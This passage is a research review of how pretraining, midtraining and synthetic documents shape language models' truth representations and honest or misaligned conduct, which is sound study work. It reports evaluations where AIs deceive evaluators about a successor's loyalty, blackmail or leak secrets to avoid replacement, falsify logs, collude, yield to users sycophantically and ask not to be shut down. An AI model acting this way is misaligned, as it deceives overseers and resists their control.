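A model that perfectly separates real things from invented ones scores 1, and a model that can't tell them apart scores 0. Models trained with ordinary SDF lost much of this ability, while the model trained to believe its prompt kept most of it. That model had also trained on true claims and ordinary instructions, which may explain the difference. The score is based on the models' answers, so it can't show whether their internal representations also changed. By contrast, *What happens when you train models on false facts* used probes of internal representations and found that unrelated control beliefs in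 Llama-3 8B stayed largely stable after SDF.

To test the boundary between true and false statements, researchers would need to train matching models on corpora that differ in one feature, such as whether the documents about each subject agree. They would then probe both models on facts that none of the designed documents mention. Many of these facts should be difficult, since large models already separate true from false statements well when the facts are simple. The researchers would measure how well each model separates true from false statements about these facts, whether the separation transfers to other subjects and to the model's own lies, how entangled it is with plausibility and with the style of synthetic text, and whether changing the representation changes the model's outputs.

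The models would also need to have learned roughly the same number of the tested facts. Otherwise, one model might show better separation only because it had learned more. In the adversarial probe experiment, the researchers already included 20 facts they had not implanted, but they used them to check the probe rather than to measure whether the boundary had changed.

Even a good experiment of this kind might have different results in pretraining. SDF usually starts with a finished assistant that already has a truth direction and extensive knowledge, and it typically trains only a small set of added weights. The new documents come last and cover one subject. In pretraining, they would compete with accurate documents while the truth direction was still forming. They might have less effect on what the model learns about any one fact but more effect on the truth direction.

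Training a finished assistant on documents also has side effects. Højmark and Scheurer found that 2% to 10% of one model's responses ended in gibberish, and that some models did worse on standard tests. In a comment on their post, another researcher described adding the documents between midtraining and post-training instead. That model used the implanted facts and was as capable as one trained without the documents, so some of the side effects probably come from the order of training rather than the documents themselves.

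## Pretraining and midtraining on synthetic documents about honest AI

Synthetic documents can change what a model represents as true about cakes or Roman concrete. Developers also write them about AI systems, hoping that a model trained on many accounts of well-behaved AI will behave well itself. If this works for honesty, the documents could change how an assistant acts without making its representation of truth clearer. In experiments so far, the documents describe honesty along with other traits, and most tests measure misconduct in general.

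### Why text about AI might affect an AI's conduct

When a text begins "You are an AI assistant", a base model predicts what an AI would do next. It can draw on all the text about AI in its training data, including science fiction about machines that turn on their makers and research on how models might deceive people. *Alignment Pretraining* (Tice, Radmard and colleagues, 2026) calls it self-fulfilling misalignment when such text makes a model behave worse.

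The idea is a version of the persona hypothesis. If *k* is a kind of AI character the model has read about, then

p(lie | assistant) = Σ_k p(lie | *k*) × p(*k* | assistant)

Suppose a model has learned two kinds of AI character, an honest one that lies 5% of the time and a deceptive one that lies 80% of the time. If the model gives the assistant an equal probability of being either, the assistant lies 42.5% of the time. If new documents raise the probability of the honest character to 90%, the figure falls to 12.5%. This can happen without any change in the model's representation of honesty, because only the probabilities of the two characters have changed. Documents could also teach the model to distinguish honest from deceptive conduct more sharply, but a lower rate of lying would not show that they had.

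### The alignment pretraining experiment

Tice and colleagues compared four models with 6.9 billion parameters, each pretrained on about 500 billion tokens of web text and midtrained on another 50 billion. The first model's corpus was unfiltered, and the second's left out most text about AI. The other two corpora added synthetic documents, about 1% of the total, to the unfiltered text. These documents showed AIs behaving well in one corpus and badly in the other.

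To test the models, the researchers had Claude Opus 4.5 write 4,174 questions based on texts about AI safety. Each question describes a situation and offers two actions, one of them misaligned but useful to an AI with goals of its own. The topics include deception, flattery, hiding abilities and seeking power. In one question, an AI designing its successor can make it follow the developers' specification, or make it loyal to the AI's own values while it appears to evaluators to comply.

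For 2,671 of these questions, other language models wrote roughly 2,800 documents in which AIs in similar situations chose the aligned action and roughly 2,800 in which they chose the misaligned one. The documents also explained why the AIs avoided the alternative. Formats included news articles, research papers, textbook chapters and film plots. The remaining 1,503 questions came from a textbook and had no matching documents. The table shows how often the base models chose the misaligned action.

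| Training text | Questions with matching documents | Textbook questions |
|---|---|---|
| Unfiltered | 45% | 40% |
| Most AI text removed | 31% | 22% |
| Misaligned-AI documents added | 51% | 40% |
| Aligned-AI documents added | 9% | 6% |

Adding accounts of good conduct worked much better than removing text about AI. One commenter on the LessWrong post *alignment pretraining* suspected that much of the effect came from the similarity between the documents and the test questions. The improvement on the textbook questions was almost as large, which partly addresses this objection. But the same model wrote both sets of questions, in the same format and with the same sort of temptation, so both are fairly close to the training documents.

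The advantage also lasted through post-training, which trained every model on 2.15 million example conversations and then on pairs of better and worse answers. When prompted to be a helpful, harmless and honest assistant, the model trained on aligned documents chose the misaligned action 9% of the time, compared with 34% for the unfiltered model. The model trained on misaligned documents also did better than the unfiltered one after post-training.

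Developers could add the documents only late in the process, as Tice and colleagues did in one version, using a final stage of a billion tokens, half of them synthetic. After post-training without the special prompt, this model chose the misaligned action 15.2% of the time, compared with 13.2% when the documents were present throughout. The average score on seven capability tests fell from 49% to 47% with late documents and to 45% with documents throughout. Each run took about 20,000 H100 GPU-hours, so the researchers could not repeat runs to measure how much of this drop was due to chance.

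The headline scores combine deception with all the other topics, so a model could improve its scores by seeking power less while deceiving just as often.

### Where the gains faded

OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?* (March 2026) reports tests of the same documents on a more capable model, similar to OpenAI's o4-mini. One version of the model trained on 230,000 documents about aligned AI, another on the same number about misaligned AI, and a third on neither. OpenAI then trained all three to reason, using example answers and reinforcement learning that rewarded correct answers in subjects such as mathematics and coding. It left out safety training, which could have obscured the documents' effect.

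On the questions by Tice and colleagues, the three models ranked in the expected order, but the gaps were smaller than in the original study, and smaller still on the textbook questions. On five of the seven chat tests, the two models trained on documents had similar scores. The model trained on aligned documents did better on a test of blackmail, and the one trained on misaligned documents did better on a test of concern for human well-being. Both did at least as well as the model without documents on every chat test.

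One of the chat tests measures deception directly. OpenAI selected real ChatGPT conversations, with identifying details removed, that reliably led models to deceive the user in the next reply. A second model checked the tested model's written reasoning for signs of deception. Models trained on aligned and misaligned documents scored similarly, and neither did substantially better than models trained without these documents.

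The three models' average scores did not differ significantly in tests where they acted as agents. The model trained on aligned documents did best on tests of falsifying logs and colluding with other agents, but worst on a test that involved checking long documents. Reinforcement learning affected the results of most chat tests more than the documents did, usually for the better.

The experiment may understate the effect that synthetic documents can have. OpenAI used only 340 million tokens of them, did not mix in ordinary text, and trained on fictional scenarios rather than explanations of why an AI should behave well. OpenAI also warns that such documents might make models better at recognising tests, in which case a real improvement in scores could be misleading.

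### Salience or direction

Surprisingly, stories about AIs behaving badly make a model behave better. OpenAI tentatively suggests that stories about AIs behaving well or badly both make alignment failures more salient, so the model learns good conduct more efficiently from later rewards. One researcher on the original study goes further and attributes most of the effect to salience and little of it to the model adopting a particular character.

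The results from Tice and colleagues allow a rough check. Let *u* be the misalignment rate without added documents, *a* the rate with aligned documents and *m* the rate with misaligned ones. Then

shared effect = *u* − (*a* + *m*) / 2

directional effect = (*m* − *a*) / 2

The shared effect is the improvement that comes with either kind of document, and the directional effect is the part that depends on how the AIs in them behave. On questions with matching documents, the shared effect is 45 − 30 = 15 points and the directional effect is 21. On the textbook questions, both are 17 points. In OpenAI's chat tests, the directional effect was close to zero on average, but some shared effect remained. The behaviour described in the documents therefore matters less as the test questions become less similar to the documents.

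However, a shared effect may not come from salience. Web text already contains many accounts of misbehaving AI, so a model may learn little from more of them. Aligned documents would then have a much larger effect than misaligned ones, and the calculation would wrongly count part of that difference as a shared effect.

If salience is the right explanation, the result resembles the one for toxic forum posts, where bad examples helped a model represent what later training had to suppress. Documents about deceptive AI could then strengthen a representation of honesty as much as documents about honest AI do, and post-training would determine how the assistant behaves.

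### Teaching principles as well as conduct

Other developers have written documents about the principles an assistant should follow. In *Model Spec Midtraining*, Li, Wichers and colleagues (2026) trained models on documents discussing a specification of good behaviour, then fine-tuned them on example conversations. Examples alone often leave the reason for a behaviour unclear. An assistant that prefers cream cheese to Brie, for instance, might like affordable food or American food. The researchers trained two copies of Llama 3.1-8B on documents that gave different reasons for this preference, then fine-tuned both on the same examples about cheese. The copy trained on the affordability explanation went on to prefer affordable art and transport, while the copy trained on the pro-American explanation expressed more pro-American political views.

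Examples of honest behavior are ambiguous in the same way. One that shows an assistant admitting an error could teach a model to be honest, or only to admit errors that the user is likely to notice. Documents that explain why the assistant admitted the error might determine which lesson the model learns, but Li, Wichers and colleagues did not test this.

In the main test, a model manages a company's email, discovers that it may be replaced, and can prevent this by leaking secrets or endangering an employee. Training on the documents and then on examples reduced the rate of harmful actions from 68% to 5% in Qwen2.5-32B and from 54% to 7% in Qwen3-32B. Training only on examples with written reasoning reduced it to 48% and 14%, respectively. With enough examples, Qwen3-32B did about as well without the documents. The main results do not include a separate score for honesty.

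*Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) reports similar results for Anthropic's own models. Anthropic trained them on documents about Claude's constitution, which sets out how the company wants its models to behave, and on fictional stories about admirable AIs. The best mixture reduced the rate of blackmail in a similar scenario from 65% to 19%, although none of the stories were about blackmail. The improvement persisted through reinforcement learning, whereas most of the effect in OpenAI's study disappeared. One likely reason is that Anthropic's reinforcement learning also rewarded harmless behaviour, while OpenAI's rewarded only solving problems.

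The main tests in *Teaching Claude Why* cover blackmail, sabotage of research and framing someone for a crime, and don't directly test honesty. But one result bears on whether a model's statements about its values can be trusted. After training on the documents, models gave different answers about what Claude believes and what they themselves believe. The gap remained in Claude Opus 4.5, a production model. A model may therefore learn that Claude values honesty without fully applying this to itself.

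Google DeepMind's *synthetic document finetuning for instilling positive traits* (2026) found a related gap in Gemini 3 Flash, which learned from early versions of the documents to list the desired traits but not to display them reliably in conversation. For weeks, midtraining produced no benefit and often damaged the model's abilities, but later versions of the documents improved behaviour on most tests. The tests were again behavioural, and the one closest to honesty measured whether a model playing a therapist would endorse a client's delusions.

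### First-person reflections

In Synthetic Persona Pretraining, Minder and colleagues kept the imagined speaker's reflections to 53 tokens on average, adding only about 0.55% to the training text. In unfamiliar dilemmas, the 3-billion-parameter model trained on reflections throughout pretraining chose the risky action about 18 percentage points less often than an ordinary model. In one dilemma, an AI discovers fabricated results in the trial of a life-saving drug and must decide whether to report or hide them. Hiding them counts as deception, but the main score combines deception with other risks.

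The benefit appeared in these dilemmas only when the example conversations used in post-training had been rewritten in the same voice as the reflections, which suggests that the model has to connect the assistant with the speaker from pretraining. Once it does, it can use values that post-training never mentions. When the researchers removed every post-training example that cited a given article of their constitution, the finished model still cited that article 21% as often as usual, on average, while a model trained without reflections never cited it.

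Minder and colleagues also removed the direction in the models' activations that represents refusing a request. All their models then complied with harmful requests much more often, but those trained on reflections from the start still made better choices in the dilemmas than the others. Their values must therefore depend on something besides the refusal direction, though the experiment does not identify it or show whether a truth direction is involved.

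These results favour starting early, while those of Tice and colleagues suggest that adding the documents late works nearly as well. The studies used different tests, and the dilemmas are less similar to the training text than Tice and colleagues' questions are. An early start may matter mainly for how far good conduct generalises.

### Documents compared with question-answer pairs

A developer could teach the same content through conversations in which a user asks about the assistant's values and the assistant explains them. Kutasov and colleagues converted each of their document sets into this format and found that the original documents taught the constitution better. They suggest that a model gets used to learning facts from documents during pretraining, whereas a conversation shows only what the assistant tends to say. Training on such conversations might teach the model that what the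 assistant says is true, or it might teach the model that the assistant makes things up when asked about the subject, which is the opposite of what a developer training for honesty wants.

Brazilek and Tidmarsh (2026), in *Alignment midtraining for animals*, made a similar comparison using compassion for animals, a value that ordinary safety training largely ignores. They trained one copy of Llama 3.1 8B on a few thousand documents and another on a similar number of question-answer pairs, then scored their answers to 26 questions about animal welfare. The model trained on documents scored 76.8%, and the one trained on pairs scored 40.4%.

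The comparison was uneven, because the first model learned from 5.12 million relevant tokens and the second from only 0.19 million. The advantage also faded with unrelated instruction training. The scores were 47.9% and 41.7% after 2,500 examples, and 52.2% and 51.7% after 5,000, when the difference was no longer significant. Brazilek and Tidmarsh added the documents after the model had finished post-training, which may be why the effect wore off faster than in the experiment by Tice and colleagues. Brazilek and Tidmarsh mention honesty only as a value the method might extend to.

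### Confining bad behaviour to an invented word

Documents can also teach a model to treat bad behaviour as an exception. Some post-training data teach useful skills along with harmful habits, and a developer may want the model to learn only the skills. In inoculation prompting, the developer trains the model with a prompt that asks for the bad behaviour, then removes the prompt after training, so that the model associates the behaviour with the prompt. In *Inoculation Midtraining with Learned Neologisms*, O'Brien, Young and colleagues (2026) tried to do this with an invented token, whose meaning the model had to learn beforehand.

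Researchers midtrained a 120-billion-parameter Nvidia model on 300 million tokens of ordinary pretraining text and 300 million tokens of documents about AIs that misbehave when a particular token is present but are otherwise well aligned. They then fine-tuned the model to give risky advice with the token in its prompt, and tested it without the token. It gave risky advice 21% of the time, compared with 49% for a model that had not been trained on the documents about AIs. On six tests of broader misconduct, it misbehaved 17% of the time on average, compared with 41% for the other model. It still picked up harmless features of the training data, such as answering in German.

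But ordinary inoculation prompting worked at least as well, and the results did not reliably carry over to models with 30 or 550 billion parameters. Prompts similar to those used in training brought back some of the bad behaviour even without the token. The misconduct tests cover deception together with other topics, and the main experiments measure only the models' outputs.

The token resembles a source label, but the documents state its meaning, so the model doesn't have to infer it from a record of right and wrong claims. A developer could define a similar token for lying, but if the assistant had practised lying with that token, it would be a serious weakness if the lying spread to contexts without it.

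### Grafting and a measurement of truth

Testing documents in midtraining is expensive, because the developer must repeat post-training after every change to the corpus. Adding them to a finished assistant is cheaper but does more damage. Nutter, Roytburg and colleagues (2026), in *Pre-Training Interventions, Ex Post Facto*, propose a compromise called grafting. They train the base model on the documents, record how its weights change, and add the same change to the finished assistant:

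θ(grafted) = θ(assistant) + [θ(base after documents) − θ(base)]

where θ stands for all of a model's weights.

In one experiment, Nutter and colleagues used documents describing an AI with a peculiar habit, such as promoting itself. The documents mention invented companies and people as if they were real. Before this training, Qwen3-14B gave the fictional Tyrell Corporation a 3% chance of being real. Although the documents were unrelated to the company, this rose to 53% when the researchers trained the finished assistant directly, and to 18% with grafting. They call this loss of the boundary between real and unreal things "reality drift".

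They also looked for reality drift in the activations. They trained linear truth probes on unrelated factual statements, then applied them to statements that real and made-up things exist. The table shows the probes' average probability of truth for real things minus the average for made-up ones, in percentage points.

| Model | Original assistant | Grafted | Trained directly |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-14B | 30.0 | 18.6 | 9.7 |
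| Llama-3.3-70B | 28.6 | 20.7 | 11.1 |

This is close to the measurement needed to show whether designed documents sharpen a truth representation, because the probes test things the documents never mention. The documents blurred the representation in both models. In Qwen, most of the blurring came from real things being represented as less real. Nutter and colleagues reduced the drift measured in the models' answers by starting every document with a marker, but this also weakened the behaviour they wanted to teach.

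After Qwen3-14B was properly midtrained and then post-trained, its answers showed almost no drift, though it had received far less post-training than a commercial assistant. Training on documents about AI before post-training may therefore do little harm to the representation of truth. It would still be sensible not to present invented companies as real in documents meant to teach honesty.

Nutter and colleagues also tested a 120-billion-parameter model that other researchers had midtrained on constitutional documents. Before post-training, it never blackmailed, while a comparison model did so 19% of the time. After post-training that ended with reinforcement learning, the rates were 32.5% and 45%, respectively. Grafting the same documents onto the finished comparison model reduced its rate to 0.2%. Because the graft bypasses post-training, this result shows what the documents can do in principle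 and may greatly overstate how much of the effect would remain in a real assistant. Nutter and colleagues also ran the MASK test of honesty but left it out of their combined alignment score.

### What happened when researchers measured honesty

The clearest result for honesty is discouraging. Khursheed, Morris and Roger (2026), in *It's Just a Small Weapon*, trained gpt-oss-20b, an open model from OpenAI, to follow a constitution of five rules, including one to be honest. They trained it first on synthetic documents, then on example answers, and finally with reinforcement learning in which Claude Sonnet 4.6 rewarded answers that followed the constitution. After the documents and examples, the model lied less on MASK's factual questions. After reinforcement learning, it lied nearly as often as it had at the start, even though the constitution required honesty.

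Khursheed and colleagues do not explain the reversal. One possible reason is that a judge who sees only the answer can check whether it sounds honest but not whether the model believes it. The training still gave some protection. When the researchers later rewarded models for answering harmful requests disguised as mathematics, lying barely rose in the models trained on a constitution compared with the original model. Since gpt-oss-20b was already a finished assistant, the experiment does not show what adding such documents before post-training would have done.

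The studies differ in whether they measured honesty separately and whether they examined activations:

| Study | Honesty in the main results | Work on activations |
|---|---|---|
| Tice and colleagues | Part of a combined score | None |
| OpenAI | Separate test of deception in chat | None |
| Li, Wichers and colleagues | No separate score | None |
| Kutasov and colleagues | No separate score | None |
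| Google DeepMind | No separate score | None |
| Minder and colleagues | Truthfulness as one of 16 ranked values | Removal of the refusal direction |
| Brazilek and Tidmarsh | None | None |
| O'Brien, Young and colleagues | Part of a combined score | None |
| Nutter and colleagues | MASK, outside the combined score | Truth probes |
| Khursheed and colleagues | Rate of lying on MASK | None |

Nutter and colleagues' probes test for truth, not honesty, so none of these results shows whether documents about honest AI strengthen an internal representation of honesty or only change the model's predictions of what an assistant will do.

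Researchers could test this with the models that Tice and colleagues published, which differ mainly in the text about AI they were trained on. If the documents make honesty more salient, probes should separate honest from deceptive replies better in both models trained on synthetic documents than in the unfiltered one. If the documents only change the model's expectations, the separation should be about the same in all three, but the default assistant should be positioned closer to the honest characters in the model trained on aligned documents. Mahadik and Skapars have already measured the assistant's position in this way in a Llama model.

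## Observation of training checkpoints and tracing features back to data

The experiments described so far changed a model's training data and measured the result. Researchers can also study models trained for other purposes if the developer has published checkpoints, which are copies of the model saved during training. Checkpoints show when a feature appears and what else appears with it. They can't show that different data would have changed the feature, because the text, the amount of training and the model's other abilities all change together. Data attribution estimates which documents caused an output or internal feature. It comes closer to identifying causes, but checking the estimate still requires retraining a model.

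### Truth and what sounds true

If pretraining steadily taught models to track truth, later checkpoints should do better on claims where truth and plausibility conflict. *Generalization Dynamics of LM Pre-training* (Wen, Wu et al., 2026) tested this on two families of open models, OLMo-3 (up to 32 billion parameters) and Apertus (up to 70 billion). Each prompt starts with obvious claims and their correct labels, such as that the Eiffel Tower is in Paris (true) or that the Renaissance began in Japan (false). The labels could mark either what is true or what sounds true. The final claim distinguishes these possibilities because it is either one of 287 surprising truths, such as that a day on Mercury lasts longer than a year there, or one of 277 common misconceptions, such as that frogs are reptiles.

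Accuracy rose and fell as the models switched back and forth between following truth and following plausibility, which Wen and colleagues call mode-hopping. They found the same pattern in other tests. In one, the answers to a series of sums run 1, 2, 3 and so on, until the last sum breaks the sequence. OLMo-3 32B got 81% of these last sums right after 2.17 trillion tokens of training, none after 2.19 trillion, and 82% after 2.21 trillion.

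Random noise is an unlikely explanation. Scores on ten ordinary benchmarks stayed stable, and one extra training step on random documents barely changed the models' answers. Averaging the weights of five checkpoints reduced the hopping on the number sequences but didn't remove it.

The truth test has two weaknesses. Every surprising truth has the answer "True" and every misconception has the answer "False", so a change in score on only one set could come from a general shift towards answering "True" or "False". The test also measures only the model's answers, and a checkpoint that answers incorrectly might still represent the claim about Mercury as true.

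Wen and colleagues suggest that general and shallow rules compete for a model's limited capacity, and that the most recent training text determines which rule the model uses. To test this, they continued pretraining a 32-billion-parameter checkpoint on text selected for its effect on number-sequence test results in the original run. The model kept calculating when trained on text that had helped it calculate, kept copying the pattern when trained on text that had encouraged copying, and kept hopping between the two when trained on random text. This small experiment suggests that developers could use data to stabilise a general rule, but nobody has tried it with truth. However, OLMo-3's pretraining text is randomly ordered, so successive stretches should have almost the same mixture. If the text does cause the hopping, the differences that matter must be subtle.

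In *Scaling Laws for Safety Probes*, Wu and Wei (2026) measured the internal signal in the same models by training linear probes on pairs such as "Bruce Darnell served in United States Army" (true) and the same sentence with "United States Marine Corps" (false). Each wrong answer is true of someone else, so both sentences are plausible. The table gives the probe error (1 minus the AUROC).

| Checkpoint | OLMo-3 7B | OLMo-3 32B |
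|---|---|---|
| Early in pretraining | 0.286 | 0.177 |
| End of pretraining | 0.151 | 0.103 |
| End of midtraining | 0.105 | not reported |
| Released base model | 0.111 | 0.072 |

Probe error fell during pretraining, while the answers in the truth test kept switching. But Wu and Wei probed only six checkpoints of the smaller model and five of the larger, too few to rule out brief reversals. The lower error may also mean only that the model had learned more facts, since recall and probe accuracy rose together in the Pythia checkpoints that Ravfogel and colleagues tested.

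Midtraining is much shorter than pretraining, yet it brought the 7-billion-parameter model to about the error that the 32-billion-parameter model had at the end of pretraining. This may mean that selected text matters a lot, but developers usually also lower the learning rate in this stage, which could explain some of the improvement. Post-training reduced the errors slightly further, to 0.096 and 0.062. *How Post-Training Reshapes LLMs* (2025) also found that post-training largely preserves the truth direction in Llama-3.1-8B.

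### When models start yielding to users

Midtraining also made OLMo-3 7B much more sycophantic. Huang and Cai (2026), in *The Development of Sycophancy in Language Models*, followed this behaviour through 741 checkpoints of 30 models. In their test, a user describes an action, such as putting peanuts in cookies for a friend with a deadly nut allergy, and asks whether it was wrong or acceptable. The researchers write the model's first answer themselves, trying each verdict in turn, so that every checkpoint starts from the same position. The user then disagrees or makes a neutral remark, and the model answers again. The measure is

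capitulation = P(changes verdict | user disagrees) − P(changes verdict | neutral remark)

The neutral remark is necessary because models often change the verdict without pressure. OLMo-3 7B did so 46% of the time at the end of pretraining.

Capitulation in this model rose from 0.24 at the end of pretraining to 0.59 within 2,000 steps of midtraining, which introduced text containing instructions. The timing differed in other models. K2-Horizon 3.7B already capitulated at its first published checkpoint, while Apertus 8B capitulated little until post-training, when its score rose from 0.10 to 0.27. Between the base model and the finished assistant, capitulation typically rose or fell by only 0.11.

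Post-training therefore doesn't usually create sycophancy, but it largely determines which questions a model gives in on. In models that had preference training, the checkpoint taken right after that stage predicted most of this pattern in the finished assistant, while the base model predicted very little of it. A developer who tests a base model for sycophancy might estimate the overall level about right but fail to identify the questions on which the assistant will give in.

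In OLMo-3 7B, then, the same stage of training made truth easier to read from the activations and the model more willing to abandon an answer. Better separation of true and false statements does not guarantee firmer answers. But the two studies used different material, and most of the sycophancy questions ask for moral verdicts rather than facts. Because the researchers supplied the first answer, a model that drops it may be correcting a mistake rather than saying something it represents as false. Huang and Cai also note that corpora, training objectives and training length changed together, so they can't tell which caused the rise.

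### How often a fact has to appear

Published corpora allow researchers to count how often a model has met a fact. Merullo, Smith and colleagues (2025), in *On Linear Representations and Pretraining Data Frequency in Language Models*, compared these counts with how simply the model represents the fact. They studied 24 relations, such as a country's capital or a musician's instrument. A relation is linear if one formula works for all its subjects:

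*o* ≈ *W s* + *b*

Here *s* is the activation for the subject, such as France, in a middle layer, and *o* is the final activation, from which the model predicts Paris. The same matrix *W* and vector *b* must map Japan's activation to one that predicts Tokyo. The researchers fitted *W* and *b* on eight examples of each relation, then used them to edit the model's activations. For example, they tried to make the model answer that Miles Davis plays the guitar. The share of edits that succeed is the relation's causality score.

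They counted exposures by searching about 2 trillion tokens of training text for sequences that contained both the subject and the object. The causality score correlated with this count at 0.82, more strongly than with the frequency of the subject (0.66) or the object (0.59) alone. Scores averaged above 0.9 once a relation's subjects and objects had appeared together about 1,000 times for OLMo-7B, 2,000 times for the 6-billion-parameter GPT-J, and 4,000 times for OLMo-1B. The OLMo models had intermediate checkpoints, and their thresholds were the same early and late in pretraining.

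Models can also recall facts without representing them in this simple form. OLMo-7B named the right constellation for 84% of stars, but the relation's causality score was 44%. Each star and its constellation had appeared together only about 21 times on average.

These counts could help a developer who wants a model to recognise falsehoods, since that depends on recalling the right answers. If an important kind of fact falls well below the threshold, adding documents about it might help. But the evidence is only a correlation from three models, and frequent relations may be easier to represent for other reasons. A linear relation also differs from a truth direction, because it maps Australia to an answer whether or not that answer is correct. The counts likewise include every text that mentions Australia and Sydney together, even those that wrongly call Sydney the capital.

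A model's linear relations can also be used to estimate how often a word appears in its training data. Merullo and colleagues trained a program to do this using measurements from OLMo. Its estimates for GPT-J were within a factor of ten of the true count 65% of the time, compared with 42% when it used only the model's token probabilities and accuracy. An auditor could use such a method to estimate what an unpublished corpus covers, but not to determine whether its statements are true.

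### How influence functions work

Counting treats every mention of a fact as equal. An influence function instead estimates how much a particular document contributed to something measurable about the model, such as the probability of an answer. Call this quantity *f*, the model's weights θ and the document *z*. If *z* had counted slightly more in training, *f* would have changed in proportion to

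influence of *z* on *f* = −∇*f*(θ)ᵀ *H*⁻¹ ∇*L*(*z*, θ)

The calculation has three steps, which start at the right-hand end of the formula:

1. *The document's gradient.* ∇*L*(*z*, θ) shows how the loss on the document changes with each weight. Training moves the weights the opposite way, hence the minus sign.
2. *The inverse curvature.* The matrix *H* measures how sharply the loss on the whole corpus rises when the weights move. Multiplying by its inverse reduces movement in directions where the other documents hold the weights in place, and increases it where they don't.
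3. *The gradient of the measured quantity.* ∇*f*(θ) shows how much *f* changes when the weights move in that way.

Suppose a model has two weights, and the document's gradient is (−2, −1). If the curvature is 4 for the first weight and 1 for the second, the weights move by (0.5, 1) for each unit of extra emphasis on the document. If the gradient of *f* is (2, 1), the influence is 2 × 0.5 + 1 × 1 = 2, so 0.01 units of extra emphasis would raise *f* by about 0.02. Without the curvature, the answer would be 5, because the calculation would ignore how sharply the loss on the other documents rises when the first weight moves.

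For a model with billions of weights, *H* is far too large to compute exactly. In *Studying Large Language Model Generalization with Influence Functions*, Grosse, Bae and colleagues (2023) used an approximation that worked for models with up to 52 billion parameters. In one test, they searched for the training passages that most influenced an assistant's request not to be shut down. For a model with 810 million parameters, these passages merely shared words with the request, such as "continue" and "existing". For the largest model, the passages included a scene from a novel in which a lonely computer named Hal questions why its crew must leave.

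The largest influences were much stronger than the rest, but the total influence was still spread over many passages. The researchers could search only a fraction of the corpus, so they probably missed some influential passages.

### Stating a fact and influencing the answer

In *Scalable Influence and Fact Tracing for Large Language Model Pretraining*, Chang, Rajagopal and colleagues (2024) tested whether a model learns a fact mainly from documents that state it. They used a model with 8 billion parameters and all 365 million passages of its pretraining corpus, C4. For each of about 5,400 facts, they retrieved ten passages with a keyword search and ten with their influence method, TrackStar. They then gave the finished model one extra training step on each passage and measured how much the probability of the right answer rose.

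| Method | A passage in the top ten states the fact | Average rise in the answer's probability |
|---|---|---|
| Keyword search | 84.5% | 0.83 points |
| TrackStar | 51.5% | 2.11 points |

The keyword search was better at finding statements of the fact, but TrackStar's passages changed the answer more. Many of these passages give the model an association it can use to guess. When the question is where Alemayehu Shumye died (Addis Ababa), the top passage is about a professor in California also called Alemayehu. Other passages support an inference, such as that someone born in Amsterdam probably spoke Dutch, and a few are irrelevant. TrackStar found more passages that state the fact as models grew and trained for longer, so more capable models may rely more on explicit statements.

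Chang and colleagues also traced about 1,600 wrong answers. Only 7% of the influential passages stated the wrong answer, and many of those answers turned out to be acceptable alternatives, such as "actor" for the comedian Ricky Gervais. Most of the errors seem to be guesses from partial information. Removing false statements from the corpus would not fix such errors, and adding accurate statements about poorly covered subjects would probably do more to reduce them. However, the questions covered both obscure and famous subjects, so the result may not apply to popular misconceptions, which many documents state.

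### Aiming attribution at a probe

The quantity *f* doesn't have to be an answer. It can be anything with a gradient, including the output of a probe. *Attributing Learned Concepts in Neural Networks to Training Data* (2023) did this early on for image classifiers. For truth, a suitable choice would be the gap between a probe's average scores on true and false statements:

*f*(θ) = average of *w* · *h* over true statements − average of *w* · *h* over false statements

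The gap should identify documents that move the two groups apart, provided the statements cover many subjects, whereas a score for one false sentence would mostly identify documents that affect what the model represents about that sentence. The gap would still be an imperfect measure, because the formula holds *w* fixed, while different training data might also rotate the truth direction.

In *Concept Influence*, Kowal, Paulo and colleagues (2026) applied the idea to language models, using directions for "evil" and sycophantic behaviour instead of truth. They fine-tuned two models on datasets in which half the examples were bad, such as harmful medical advice. They ranked the examples by their influence on the direction, removed the top ones and retrained. This reduced the bad behaviour more than removing the top examples ranked by ordinary influence functions.

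A much faster method measures only how far each example's activations lie along the direction, without computing gradients. It took 57 seconds for 1,000 examples, versus 1,170 for the full method, and often worked about as well. But it sometimes failed when the training examples looked unlike the behaviour, as when mistakes in mathematics made a model more "evil". The method could fail in the same way for a truth direction, because the documents that create it don't have to resemble false statements.

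The most relevant study of pretraining is *Mechanistic Data Attribution* (Chen, Luo and Pan, 2026), which traced induction heads in Pythia models with 14 to 160 million parameters back to training data. An induction head is an attention head that continues repeated patterns. If "A B" appeared earlier in a text, the head makes "B" more likely after the next "A". The passages that most influenced these heads were repetitive, often computer markup such as LaTeX and XML.

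Chen and colleagues confirmed the influence estimates by retraining models. Removing the most influential passages, at most a tenth of the total, made the heads form later, and repeating them made the heads form sooner. Removing or repeating random passages had no such effect. The heads ended up equally strong either way. The top tenth of passages accounted for up to half of the total influence, but the rest of the corpus was enough to produce the same heads later. If a truth direction forms in the same way, choosing documents by influence might speed it up without making it stronger in the end.

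### What stands in the way of tracing a truth probe

No published study appears to have traced a truth or honesty probe back to pretraining documents. The closest is *From Reweighting to Rewriting* (2026), which trains a probe to distinguish answerable from unanswerable questions and measures how strongly fine-tuning examples, rather than pretraining documents, align with the probe's direction. Recognising that a question is unanswerable matters for honesty, but it is different from representing a statement as false.

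The storage and computation required are one obstacle, though perhaps not the most serious. Chang and colleagues needed 87 terabytes to store compressed gradients for the 160 billion tokens of C4. A corpus of 5 trillion tokens, split into passages of the same length, would need about 2,700 terabytes. But the stored gradients can be reused for new queries, which could include a probe's output. Anyone who already had these gradients would need to compute little more than the gradient of the probe.

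Approximation error is harder to avoid. The formula describes small changes around one set of weights, and Grosse and colleagues expect it to miss large rearrangements of a model's representations and the formation of complex circuits. The abrupt appearance of the truth signal in the toy models would be such a change. Chen and colleagues reduced the problem by computing influence during the short period when induction heads form. But in Pythia the truth signal kept improving almost to the end of pretraining, so there may be no short period to study.

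The effect may also be spread over millions of documents. If the Truth Co-occurrence Hypothesis is right, ordinary documents on every subject each contribute slightly, and noise in the estimates could easily hide the differences between them. Summing the scores by website or topic might help, but Matlin, Chakraborty and colleagues (2026) warn in *Data Attribution Should Steer Pretraining* that a sum of individual scores does not equal the effect of the whole group, and that broad groups can hide opposing effects.

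Matlin and colleagues also distinguish a document's past influence from its future value. A document that helped a model learn something may add nothing once the model has learned it, while one that had no effect early on may become useful later. Even a correct ranking of the documents that contributed to a truth direction would therefore not show which documents a developer should add next.

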